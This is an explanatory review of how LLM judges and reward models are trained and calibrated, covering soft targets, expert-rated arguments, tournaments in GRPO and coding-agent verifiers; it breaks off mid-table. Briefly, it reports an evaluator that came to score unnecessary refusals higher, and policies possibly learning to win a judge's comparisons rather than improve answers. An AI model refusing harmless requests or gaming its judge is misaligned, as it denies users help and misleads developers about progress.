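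Single digits are convenient because most models treat each one as a single token, whereas 10 takes two. If the judge reasons in writing first, the software has to find the digit that gives the score, since the reasoning may contain phrases like "Step 2". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that handle images, describes searching for the word "Score" and, if that fails, using the last digit in the text. Written reasoning also tends to concentrate the probability on one digit, which removes most of the advantage of taking the mean. The same method works for a yes-or-no verdict, which *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses for correctness.

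None of this puts the judge's ratings on the scale humans use, so a judge may give 0.74 where experts would give 0.4. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) corrects this afterwards with a regression that predicts the human score from the judge's score and written rationale. The alternative is to train the judge itself on human ratings.

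### Training on more than the mean

The obvious loss, the squared error between the mean and the expert's grade h, constrains only the mean of the judge's ten output probabilities. If the expert's grade is halfway up the scale, a judge can reach zero loss by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. That distribution describes an answer that is either worthless or perfect, although the expert thought it middling. Its spread would mislead anyone who used it to measure the judge's uncertainty.

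*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) avoids this with a *Gaussian soft target*, a bell curve over the ten digits centred on the expert's grade. With a width w, the target and the loss are

t(k) ∝ exp(−(k − h)² / 2w²)

loss = −[t(0) log p(0) + … + t(9) log p(9)]

The table shows three predictions for an expert grade of 4.5, with a width of one digit chosen for illustration.

| Prediction | Mean | Squared error of the mean | Soft-target loss |
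|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 on every digit | 4.5 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 0.49 on 0, 0.49 on 9, the rest spread evenly | 4.5 | 0 | 5.99 |

The soft target also allows for imprecision in expert ratings. If the expert says 7, ordinary cross-entropy on that single digit treats probability on 6 as no better than probability on 0. The soft target penalizes near misses less than distant ones.

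The method pulls the targets for the best and worst answers towards the middle of the scale. A bell curve centred on 9 is cut off above 9, so its mean is lower than 9. On the 0-to-1 scale, the target for a perfect answer has a mean of 0.94 if the curve is one digit wide and 0.86 if it is two digits wide. For a worthless answer, the means are 0.06 and 0.14. A judge that matched every target would rank answers correctly but give ratings too close to the middle. A developer could undo this with a fixed correction, since the shift is the same for every prompt.

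### Expert ratings of arguments

The judge learned from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a collection of critiques of arguments in philosophy, decision theory, AI safety and politics. These subjects have no answer key. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people who disagree about a conclusion can still often agree on whether an objection to a particular argument succeeds. Here, the state is the argument, which they call a position, and the action is the critique.

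Their paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, including clarity and correctness. The overall rating is 1 if the critique refutes the position and is otherwise well made, 0.5 if it poses a significant problem, and 0 if it poses none. A short critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated almost all the critiques, so the ratings largely reflect her judgment.

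One position is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The first critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated it between 0 and 0.05, because that premise only describes what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise has the moral content, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the first critique 0.9.

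Cooper and colleagues' main measure is the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, which compares every two critiques of the same position. The loss for a pair is zero if the judge puts them in the expert's order, the difference between the expert's ratings if it reverses them, and half that difference if it ties them. Reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of 0.02, while reversing the two about Aunt Dahlia can give a loss of a full point. The measure averages the losses within each position and then across positions. Random ratings scored 0.173, and the best model in the paper, GPT-5, scored 0.080.

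### A judge for conceptual reasoning

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* started from Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers wanted the judge to give a rating in a single pass, without written reasoning. Ratings given after written reasoning vary between attempts, so a stable estimate takes several. Training a judge to reason would also require examples of good human reasoning, which are far more work to produce than ratings.

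They first checked how much rating in a single pass increases ranking error. Without training, Qwen had a ranking error of 0.1082 in a single pass and 0.0997 when it reasoned in writing and they averaged three attempts. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.0651 and 0.0501. Opus's token probabilities aren't available, so its single-pass rating was the average of eight ratings given with extended thinking switched off.

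The researchers then trained a small add-on to Qwen with the Gaussian soft target. They split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and, for each split, trained for three passes through the training data. The ranking error on the test critiques fell in all five splits. Training closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 with full reasoning, and the trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

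Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. In one test split, the expert had rated 58 critiques written by language models at 0.1 or lower. The untrained judge gave them an average of 0.72 and scored 29 per cent at 0.9 or more. After training, it scored none of them that high. For 42 equally poor critiques written by people, the share scored that high fell from 10 per cent to zero.

The untrained average of 0.72 is a large error of scale, and training evidently reduced it. The fall to zero is weaker evidence that the judge learned to tell good critiques from bad, because a judge that had stopped giving anything 0.9 would produce the same result. A wide soft target could cause that by itself, as the figure of 0.86 for a perfect answer shows. The fall in ranking error is better evidence, since compressing the scores doesn't change their order.

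The judge could also have learned to spot a style. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. They also deliberately included some critiques that earlier judges had overrated. To test whether the trained judge relied on style, the researchers had the critiques reworded, and it kept its advantage. That rules out dependence on particular wordings, though other superficial cues could survive a paraphrase. On translations into Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of the five splits.

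Short training may explain part of that. On split 4, the researchers trained a second version for twelve epochs. This version used 262 training critiques instead of 343 because they set some aside for validation.

| Ranking error on split 4 | Untrained | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

Training for twelve epochs cut the English error by 52 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for three epochs, and nearly closed the gap between the languages. The result comes from one data split, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but a few hundred expert ratings were clearly enough to change the judge substantially.

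### What a ranking error cannot detect

The researchers trained the judge on absolute ratings but evaluated it on how it ranked critiques of the same position. Suppose the expert rates two critiques of one position 0 and 0.3, and two critiques of another 0.7 and 1. A judge that scores each pair 0.5 and 0.6, in the same order as the expert, has a ranking error of zero. A developer who kept every critique scored above 0.55 would keep the one worth 0.3 and discard the one worth 0.7. Like the Bradley–Terry loss, the ranking error doesn't change when a shift c(s) that depends only on the position is added to the judge's scores. It therefore doesn't measure whether the judge learned to score critiques of different positions on the same scale, which is the main thing that training on ratings adds. It also excludes the 163 of 442 positions that have only one critique.

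Cooper and colleagues chose squared error knowing that it rewards caution. A judge that must say whether critiques are worth 0 or 1, and is right 80 per cent of the time, has a squared error of 0.20 if it answers 0 and 1, but 0.16 if it answers 0.2 and 0.8. Squared error also rewards a judge for knowing that the average critique in the collection is worth a little over 0.3, which Cooper and colleagues don't consider an interesting skill. Only a few of the leading models they tested had a lower squared error than a constant guess of that average.

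That is a fair reason to leave squared error out of a test of philosophical ability, but it is also a reason to include it in a test of calibration. A judge that is right 80 per cent of the time should answer 0.2 and 0.8, and a judge that rates the average critique 0.6 will mislead anyone who applies a threshold. Cooper and colleagues accept that for some uses a 0.9 from the model must mean roughly the same as a 0.9 from an expert. For these they offer a second measure, a weighted average of absolute errors on the overall rating and the other dimensions.

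The two measures can rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower ranking error than GPT-5 nano (0.118 against 0.152) but a higher absolute loss (0.375 against 0.312). GPT-5 did best on both. On the critiques that a second expert had also rated, GPT-5's absolute loss was 0.208, while that expert's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses the absolute loss to test other models on LMCA, and the same test would show whether the conceptual reasoning judge kept the expert's scale. But the absolute loss is not a pure measure of calibration. If 60% of experts would rate a critique 0 and the rest would rate it 1, a judge would minimize its expected absolute error by answering 0, although the mean rating is 0.4.

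The public leaderboard for LMCA, which now has 1,461 critiques, uses a third measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Because this measure pools critiques of different positions, a judge scores lower if its ratings run too high for some positions and too low for others. Adding 0.3 to every rating or halving every rating doesn't change the correlation.

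### Grades learned from preferences

Expert ratings are scarce, and most human feedback on language models consists of comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to get a distribution over grades out of them. Its *ordinal probabilistic reward model*, or OPRM, reads probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 in the way described above. It then asks how likely the preferred answer is to get the higher grade if each answer's grade is drawn independently from its distribution:

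P(a₁ beats a₂) = Σ p₁(i) × [p₂(1) + … + p₂(i − 1)], summed over the grades i

Suppose a₁ is rated 6 or 8 with equal probability, and a₂ is rated 5 or 7 with equal probability. An 8 is higher than both of a₂'s possible ratings and a 6 is higher only than the 5, so the probability P that a₁ is rated higher is 0.75. Training minimises −log P. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this loss did 1.1 to 2.1 per cent better on four benchmarks than the same model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

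Comparisons still don't determine how high or low the grades should be. A 2 beats a 1 with certainty, and a 9 beats an 8 with certainty, so the loss is the same whether the judge grades both answers as poor or both as excellent. The fixed scale limits any such shift to eight grades. But the loss also pushes the two answers' grades apart, because moving a small probability ε from grade k to k + 1 for the preferred answer raises P by ε × p₂(k), which is never negative. Training may therefore move the grade of the slightly better of two dreadful essays towards 9.

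Even so, when OPRM graded 100 answers that experts had picked as good and 100 they had picked as bad, it gave most of the good ones grades above 5 and most of the bad ones grades below 5. The comparisons can't fully explain this. The prompt also tells the model that 1 to 3 means bad, 4 to 6 normal and 7 to 9 good, and the model had already learned how people use such scales.

To anchor the grades more firmly, the researchers labelled the answers bad, normal or good and trained the model to put its probability in the matching third of the scale. With this restriction alone, if one answer is good and the other bad, every combination of a 7, 8 or 9 with a 1, 2 or 3 counts equally, so training no longer favours a 9 over a 7. Their method, *region flooding tuning*, widens the set of permitted combinations from a square to a triangle on the grid of grade pairs, so that training again pushes the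 better answer's grade up and the worse one's down.

The table gives results on RewardBench. To measure calibration, the researchers added up the probabilities within each third of the scale and compared the resulting tiers with labels checked by GPT-4o and people. The first accuracy column apparently counts answers placed in the right tier. The last column shows results on the usual test, picking the better of two answers.

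| 32-billion-parameter evaluator | Accuracy on tiers (%) | ECE on tiers (%) | Accuracy on pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without this training | 69.56 | 26.72 | – |
| OPRM, preferences only | 81.04 | 10.62 | 91.3 |
| OPRM with region flooding tuning | 90.90 | 5.18 | 88.9 |

Training on preferences alone cut the calibration error by 60 per cent, so a ranking loss can improve a scale that the model already has. Adding tier labels halved the remaining error and raised tier accuracy by ten points, but pair accuracy fell by 2.4 points. The researchers attribute this drop to noisy labels, most of which came from GPT-4o with some manual correction. On a benchmark of answers that can be checked for correctness, the tier labels raised accuracy from 66.1 to 67.3 per cent.

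An ECE of 5.18 per cent is good evidence of calibration for single answers, which the preference-trained models in earlier sections mostly lacked. The measure is coarse, however, because confusing 7s with 9s would not worsen a judge's result. The standard for "good" is also roughly GPT-4o's, since GPT-4o helped to label both the training and the test data. When six human experts labelled role-playing dialogues instead, region flooding tuning improved every measure. After the tuned model was trained on a mixture of these dialogues and general data, its top-scoring answer was one the experts had called good in 55.8 per cent of cases, compared with 54.1 per cent for plain OPRM and 51.2 per cent for Bradley–Terry.

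### Grades from users' reactions

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) train reward models for simulated robots from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", but use only the order of the ratings. They draw one attempt from each class, rank the attempts by predicted reward and penalise the squared difference between rank and class. An earlier method trained the model to predict similar values for every attempt in a class. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the earlier method can exclude the person's true reward function, while theirs always allows it if the ratings contain no errors. However, under their method, any reward function that puts the attempts in the right order fits equally well.

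Peng and colleagues' evaluator, WildReward, keeps more of the scale. Its training ratings come from real conversations with chatbots. A language model reads the user's next message and grades the previous answer from 1 (outright rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82 per cent were neutral, 17 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive. After discarding neutral cases and recovering some implicit praise, the researchers had 186,000 graded answers.

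The training method, *ordinal regression*, replaces one four-way grade y with three yes-or-no questions: is the grade above 1, above 2, above 3? Each has its own cross-entropy loss, and the reward is the expected grade:

r(s, a) = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. The losses don't assume that the steps between grades are equal, but the sum treats them as equal.

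A judge that learns its scale from users also learns from their unjustified complaints. Some users had complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request, and the researchers corrected 572 such labels. In a test of the 4-billion-parameter version, the corrections raised accuracy at preferring a proper refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent. They seem to have raised the scores of refusals in general, including unnecessary ones.

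WildReward's ECE of 2.76 per cent measures preference calibration, not the accuracy of these grades. The gap between two scores still helps identify which comparisons to trust. Accuracy was about 78 per cent for all pairs and 87 per cent for the half with the widest gaps.

In a separate test that compares answers across prompts, Peng and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve on 948 answers from held-out conversations. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen answer users liked scores higher than a randomly chosen one they disliked. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained on preference pairs. Part of that lead could come from recognising which conversations tend to go well, whatever the chatbot answers. That is information about the level of the grades, but the test doesn't show that the predicted grades are accurate, because applying any strictly increasing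 function to the scores would leave the area unchanged. The grades could easily be checked directly, because P(y > 2) is already a probability that the user reacts well, and the 948 labels record whether the user did.

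## Scoring one answer, comparing pairs and running tournaments during reinforcement learning

The judges in the previous section graded existing answers, but a judge used during reinforcement learning has to evaluate new answers at every step, and its errors shape the policy. Developers depend on judges most for open-ended writing, such as research reports, where there is no answer key. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt, so only the differences between those answers' rewards matter. The judge can supply these differences by scoring each answer alone or by comparing the answers with one another.

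### Counting judge calls

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt. *Pointwise* scoring takes eight calls to the judge, one per answer. Comparing *all pairs* takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 calls, and each answer's reward is the fraction of its seven comparisons that it wins.

A knockout *tournament* takes fewer calls than comparing every pair. With eight answers, it takes four comparisons in the first round, two in the second and one in the final, for a total of seven calls. An answer earns a point for each win. A single bracket measures quality badly, because the second-best answer scores nothing if it meets the best one in the first round. Drawing several brackets at random and adding up the points corrects for this, and three brackets take 21 calls.

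The difference in the number of calls grows with the size of the group. For 64 answers, pointwise scoring takes 64 calls, three brackets take 189 and comparing all pairs takes 2,016. The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, though, because the judge has to read two answers for each comparison. Pointwise scoring can also take more than one call per answer. A judge that scores six criteria separately needs 48 calls for eight answers.

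### Tournament-GRPO

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the three formats on research questions. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, searched the web, opened pages and wrote a long answer. The judge was a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. Before training, GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each question and marked how important each was. All the methods used the same criteria. In the tournament, the judge read the question, the criteria and two answers, and had to pick a winner.

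The table gives the same judge's scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks. The untrained policy scored 32.13. The call count for pointwise scoring assumes one score per answer.

| Reward | Judge calls per question | Training time (hours) | Score after epoch 1 | Score after epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, mean of five methods | 8 | 11.48 | 38.98 | 39.79 |
| Pointwise, best of the five | – | – | 42.79 | 50.71 |
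| All pairs | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournament, 1 bracket | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Tournament, 2 brackets | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Tournament, 3 brackets | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Tournament, 4 brackets | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

After the first epoch, running three brackets scored 6.03 points higher than comparing all pairs, with a quarter fewer calls and 23.5 per cent less training time. It still took almost six times as long as pointwise scoring. The number of calls can't explain this, since a single bracket took five times as long as pointwise scoring despite needing fewer calls. Brackets are presumably slower partly because comparisons involve more text and each round has to wait for the one before.

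The pointwise average of 38.98 understates how well pointwise scoring can perform. GDPO, one of the five methods, had matched all-pairs comparison by the second epoch. It normalises the scores for each criterion separately before combining them, so some of the weakness of pointwise rewards may come from how developers combine the scores.

Results did not consistently improve with more brackets, although more brackets should make the reward more reliable. Three brackets did best after the first epoch but worst after the second, when four did best. When Yang and colleagues had a different model score the first-epoch policies, four brackets scored 43.06 and three scored 38.71, the reverse of their order under the original judge. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the 6.03-point lead is for the best of several settings, so it probably overstates the benefit.

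The general advantage over pointwise scoring is better supported. Under the second judge, every tournament setting tested scored higher than comparing all pairs (35.50) and the best pointwise method (33.53). Tournaments also beat the standard pointwise versions of GRPO when the researchers used a smaller policy or a different training judge. The differences were small on the medical benchmark HealthBench-Professional, where tournaments scored 51.05 to 52.54, comparing all pairs scored 51.69 and pointwise scoring reached at most 50.55.

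### What a tournament score means

After the last bracket, Yang and colleagues rescale the points within the group:

reward = (answer's points − lowest points) / (highest points − lowest points)

The answer with the most wins gets 1 and the answer with the fewest gets 0, whether the eight reports are all excellent or all useless. Every bracket awards seven points in total, just as win rates over all pairs always average one half. The reward therefore can't show that the whole group is poor or that the policy is improving, so Yang and colleagues tracked progress with separate tests. The only absolute part of their reward is an extra point for following the required format.

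Losing the level of a pointwise score doesn't affect the policy update, because GRPO would have subtracted it anyway. But the developer can no longer look at the rewards before the subtraction, notice that all eight answers scored 2 out of 10, and drop the prompt or pass it to a human.

Forced choices are also a problem when the answers are equally good. Eight equal pointwise scores produce no update, but a tournament without ties must pick winners. Rescaling then stretches the accidental differences over the full range from 0 to 1.

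One published example suggests that wins can be accidental. The prompt asked for a research methodology on poor sanitation in South African low-cost housing, and the researchers ran eight answers through two brackets. The answer with the highest reward had three points out of a possible six. Winning a bracket takes three wins, so each bracket's champion must have lost its first match in the other bracket. A judge that ranked the eight answers consistently would have picked the same champion both times.

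### A result in favour of all pairs

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Tournament-GRPO*, reports a different order of methods. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general chat prompts and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. The average was 61.49 with ranking by all pairs, 57.82 with the tournament and 56.09 with the best pointwise method.

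Their own method compares each pair on each criterion separately and allows ties. It gives more weight to criteria that separate the current answers and less to criteria that duplicate one another. It scored 63.02 with 112 calls per group. Using one call to judge a pair on all the criteria brought the count back to 28, and the score was 62.23.

They also ran the most direct test of the format itself. They kept their way of constructing the reward but filled it with independent scores instead of comparisons, and the average fell by 5.16 points. The loss was very uneven:

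| Benchmark | From comparisons | From independent scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 85.35 | 72.33 | 13.02 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 41.23 | 36.91 | 4.32 |
| WildBench | 61.83 | 60.40 | 1.43 |
| WritingBench | 63.66 | 61.81 | 1.85 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also use a judge to compare the policy's answer with another model's, and the same model served as judge in training and testing. Some of the advantage may therefore come from learning what wins comparisons with this judge rather than from writing better answers. The gains on the other two benchmarks are small relative to the extra computation. Over the whole training run, the judge processed 2 billion tokens with the full method, 0.52 billion with the 28-call version and 0.07 billion with the best pointwise method.

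### Reversed orders, ties and irrelevant features

When a model compares two answers, its verdict may depend on which comes first, a problem that cannot arise when it scores a single answer. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for edited images by showing three models the same pairs in both orders and counting how often the preferred image changed.

| Judge | Verdict changed (%) | Accuracy, first order (%) | Accuracy, reversed order (%) |
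|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 54.7 | 51.3 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 44.1 | 63.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 25.5 | 65.8 | 65.8 |

The 9-billion-parameter model contradicted itself on slightly more than half the pairs, the rate expected from tossing a coin for each verdict being exactly half. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this inconsistency, because each contradictory pair contributes one right verdict and one wrong one. The largest model was equally accurate in both orders, even though its verdict changed with the order on a quarter of the pairs. These rates are for images and may not carry over to text or to stronger judges.

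Shuffling the answers, as Yang and colleagues do, keeps any one answer from always benefiting from its position, but it doesn't remove the noise. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results turns contradictory verdicts into ties, but takes 56 calls for eight answers.

Scoring answers one at a time also produces ties. When the 9-billion-parameter model scored images this way, it gave equal scores to 40.9 per cent of the pairs in one image-generation benchmark and 56.6 per cent in another. Bai and colleagues trained it as a pointwise judge, which cut the ties to 12.2 and 20.7 per cent. Reading the rating from token probabilities, as in the previous section, can also separate tied answers.

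It is less clear which format is more easily swayed by irrelevant features. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubric scores with preferences, found that word count, sentence length and the number of headings partly predicted pairwise choices, particularly those of GPT-5.4-mini. But longer answers may be better, and a correlation in one format doesn't show that the other is less susceptible. A controlled test would pad an answer without changing its content and count how often each format changed its verdict. In the same benchmark, the win rates from rubric scores did not differ significantly from 50 per cent for any pair of quality levels after correction for multiple tests, which would limit their use as a reward even if they resisted padding.

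### Single-answer judges trained on pairs

Pointwise judges take little compute to run, but the ratings needed to train them are expensive. Preference pairs are plentiful, and the Bradley–Terry loss can use them to train a scorer for single answers, though that scorer outputs a number without reasoning first. Two similar methods train a judge to write a critique and then give a score.

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, proceed as follows:

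1. The judge reads the preferred answer alone and evaluates it four times, each time with a critique and a score.
2. It does the same for the rejected answer.
3. An evaluation of the preferred answer earns +1 if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and −1 otherwise. An evaluation of the rejected answer earns +1 if its score is below the preferred answer's average, and −1 otherwise.
4. GRPO makes the evaluations with higher rewards more likely.

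Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 6, averaging 7, and the rejected answer gets 8, 7, 6 and 5, averaging 6.5. The preferred answer's first three evaluations earn +1 because their scores are above 6.5, and the 6 earns −1. For the rejected answer, the 6 and the 5 earn +1 because they are below 7. If people had found one answer much better, a score must be on the correct side of the other answer's average by more than a point to earn +1.

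The researchers trained four 32-billion-parameter evaluators on the same 21,000 or so human preference pairs.

| Evaluator | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, squared error | 70.7 | 67.1 |
| Single score, Bradley–Terry loss | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| Judge that compares two answers | 84.3 | 71.1 |

IRPM nearly matches the comparing judge on average. Its lead over Bradley–Terry comes partly from the written critique. Removing the critique from an 8-billion-parameter version lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points.

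When supplying rewards for eight answers, IRPM needs eight calls, whereas RRM, a judge that compares each answer with four others, needs 32. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with IRPM's rewards improved from 47.9 to 54.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and did better than one trained with RRM. Averaging four IRPM evaluations of each answer raised the result to 56.6 per cent but took as many calls as RRM.

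*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) rewards evaluations in nearly the same way, but its judge also supplements a fixed list of criteria with ones it writes for each prompt. Compared with a Bradley–Terry model of the same size and training data, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored slightly lower on RewardBench (84.3 per cent against 86.3) and much higher on RM-Bench (78.7 against 70.3). RM-Bench includes answers that differ in style as well as content, and at its hardest level the judge scored 74.7 against 56.2. Reasoning from explicit criteria may make a judge less swayed by style, although this comparison can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the training method.

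How much this helps depends on the answers available. When each evaluator picked the best of eight answers from a weak 4-billion-parameter model, PaTaRM's picks beat a reference model on AlpacaEval 20.0 per cent of the time, compared with 14.7 per cent for Bradley–Terry's. With answers from GPT-4o-mini, both evaluators' picks won 59.9 per cent of the time.

Both papers found that the size of the reward for a correct ordering matters. Song and colleagues tried a reward that kept growing with the gap between the scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The judge's scores moved towards the ends of the scale and training collapsed. Jian and colleagues saw a collapse with a constant reward, which was the same for a tiny gap as for a large one. Their stable version gave a reward of 1.2 for a gap of up to 2 points and 1.4 for anything larger. Together, these results seem to show that the reward can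 grow with the gap, but only up to a limit. Bai and colleagues' results with images are compatible with this. A Bradley–Terry reward drove the scores to opposite extremes, and they replaced it with one that stops growing once the scores are far enough apart.

Avoiding extreme scores is not enough for calibration. Song and colleagues want scores that are calibrated and comparable across sets of answers. Their judge scores each answer separately, so an answer's score doesn't depend on its competitors, unlike in a tournament. But the training reward only compares scores for the same prompt. Like the Bradley–Terry loss, it therefore doesn't set a common level across prompts.

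### Anchoring comparisons to yes-or-no criteria

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) get the order from comparisons and the level from a separate set of questions. They apply this to search, where the state is a query and the actions are documents that a system might return.

A judge first compares documents in batches of ten, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives each document a score θ. The judge then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, ranging from whether its topic is related to the query to whether it treats the topic in depth. *Item response theory*, which examiners use to put test-takers on one scale, connects the two. Here the documents take the test:

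P(document passes criterion c) = σ(γ(τθ + α − β))

The difficulty β and sharpness γ depend only on the criterion, while α and τ vary by query. α supplies the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, and τ scales differences in θ. Because τ is positive, the order of answers within a query never changes.

Suppose the raw comparisons give the best document for each of two queries the same score, θ = 1, and τ is 1 for both. The first document answers its query directly, and the second is only on topic. The fit might set α to 1 for the first query and −3 for the second, which puts the documents at 2 and −2. Their chances of passing the criterion "directly answers the question" are then 0.82 and 0.04, using the published values β = 0.71 and γ = 1.16.

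Schmidt and colleagues checked the result against 7,080 grades from 46 people. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. ECE measured against the judge's own yes-or-no answers fell from 0.371 to 0.017, but this mainly shows that the formula fits the judge. ECE against the human grades is more useful, and it was 0.054 when the score was read as the probability that a person finds the document useful. The people answered questions similar to the judge's criteria, which probably improved the agreement with human grades.

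The fitted τ varied about threefold between queries, so a single Platt fit would not have been enough. The criteria alone distinguished search systems about as well as the full method. The comparisons also separated documents that passed the same criteria. Three other language models preferred the resulting top-ten lists in at least 80 per cent of the cases where they had a preference.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, similarly found that comparisons determined the order of the images while expert ratings fixed the scale. With scores anchored to the ratings, two ways of fitting the experts' comparisons gave results that differed by an average of 0.157 on a five-point scale. Without the anchor, the rankings still agreed closely, but the scores differed by 0.343 to 0.517.

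Schmidt and colleagues suggest using their calibrated score as a reward in reinforcement learning, but did not test this. Each query in their main experiments had 150 documents, whereas a group of eight answers would give only 40 yes-or-no verdicts, before any repeats, for estimating α and τ. Standard GRPO would also cancel most of the calibration, because it subtracts the group's average, which removes α, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes τ. The calibration would be more useful outside the update, for example in deciding which prompts have no acceptable answer yet.

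### What developers disclose

Developers of leading models publish little about the format of their judges. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the technical report on DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model, describes rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. A generative reward model writes out its evaluation, but it can evaluate one answer or several, so the term doesn't specify the format. The survey also lists Kimi K2, Qwen3 and GLM-5 among the systems that use rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and consistency over long dialogues. The survey says such practices are often only partly documented.

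*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports comparisons of finished systems in which ties are allowed. In one test on 168 hard factual questions, the model's agentic search beat a simpler retrieval method 102 times, lost 33 times and tied 33 times. DeepSeek may well use a different format for training rewards, where the judge has to evaluate far more answers.

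## Coding agents: choosing the best attempt versus scoring every attempt

A developer can check a coding agent's work by running tests, which isn't possible for a research report. But writing and running good tests takes effort, some tests are wrong, and a pass-or-fail result can't separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained an evaluator to predict the test result without running code. They found two evaluators that were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts but had very different effects as rewards in reinforcement learning.

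### Predicting the test result

The state here is a software repository with a reported problem. The action is the agent's whole attempt, including every file it opens, every command it runs and the final change to the code. The outcome is whether tests that failed before the change now pass.

SWE-RM reads the log of the attempt and the final change, then answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent solved the problem. Its score is the probability of YES as a share of the two:

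r = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

Training uses the ordinary next-token loss on that one word. This is the cross-entropy loss for observed outcomes, so SWE-RM learns a rating. *ExecuCritic* (2026), a later evaluator for generated programs, also takes its score from a verdict token but writes a critique first. This gave better calibration than predicting a number directly.

The starting model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them at a time. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4. About 100,000 were usable. They dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because the tests for such tasks are often unfair.

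### Equal at picking, unequal as rewards

The main comparison is between two early versions, verifier A and verifier B. AUC (area under the ROC curve) is here the chance that a solved attempt scores higher than a failed one.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Training attempts | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Solved to failed attempts in training | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Source of the attempts | Several models | Off-policy only |
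| Task collections | Several | One |
| Gain from keeping the top-scoring attempt (points) | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Effect as a reward | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |

Shum and colleagues conclude that a training reward needs good discrimination and calibration, and that success at picking the best attempt doesn't guarantee them. Their comparison is good evidence that a verifier can pick well but work poorly as a training reward. It is much weaker evidence that calibration is the reason, because verifier A also had the better AUC and learned from different data.

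*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar divergence in general-purpose reward models. Benchmark scores predicted best-of-N results well, but a high-scoring reward model could still train a policy badly if the two came from different model families. Such a mismatch is unlikely to explain the coding result, since the reward models and the policy apparently all started from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

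### Four attempts at one problem

A small example separates the three measures. An agent makes four attempts at one problem, and two evaluators, called Sound and Erratic, score them.

| Attempt | Result | Sound | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved | 0.9 | 0.9 |
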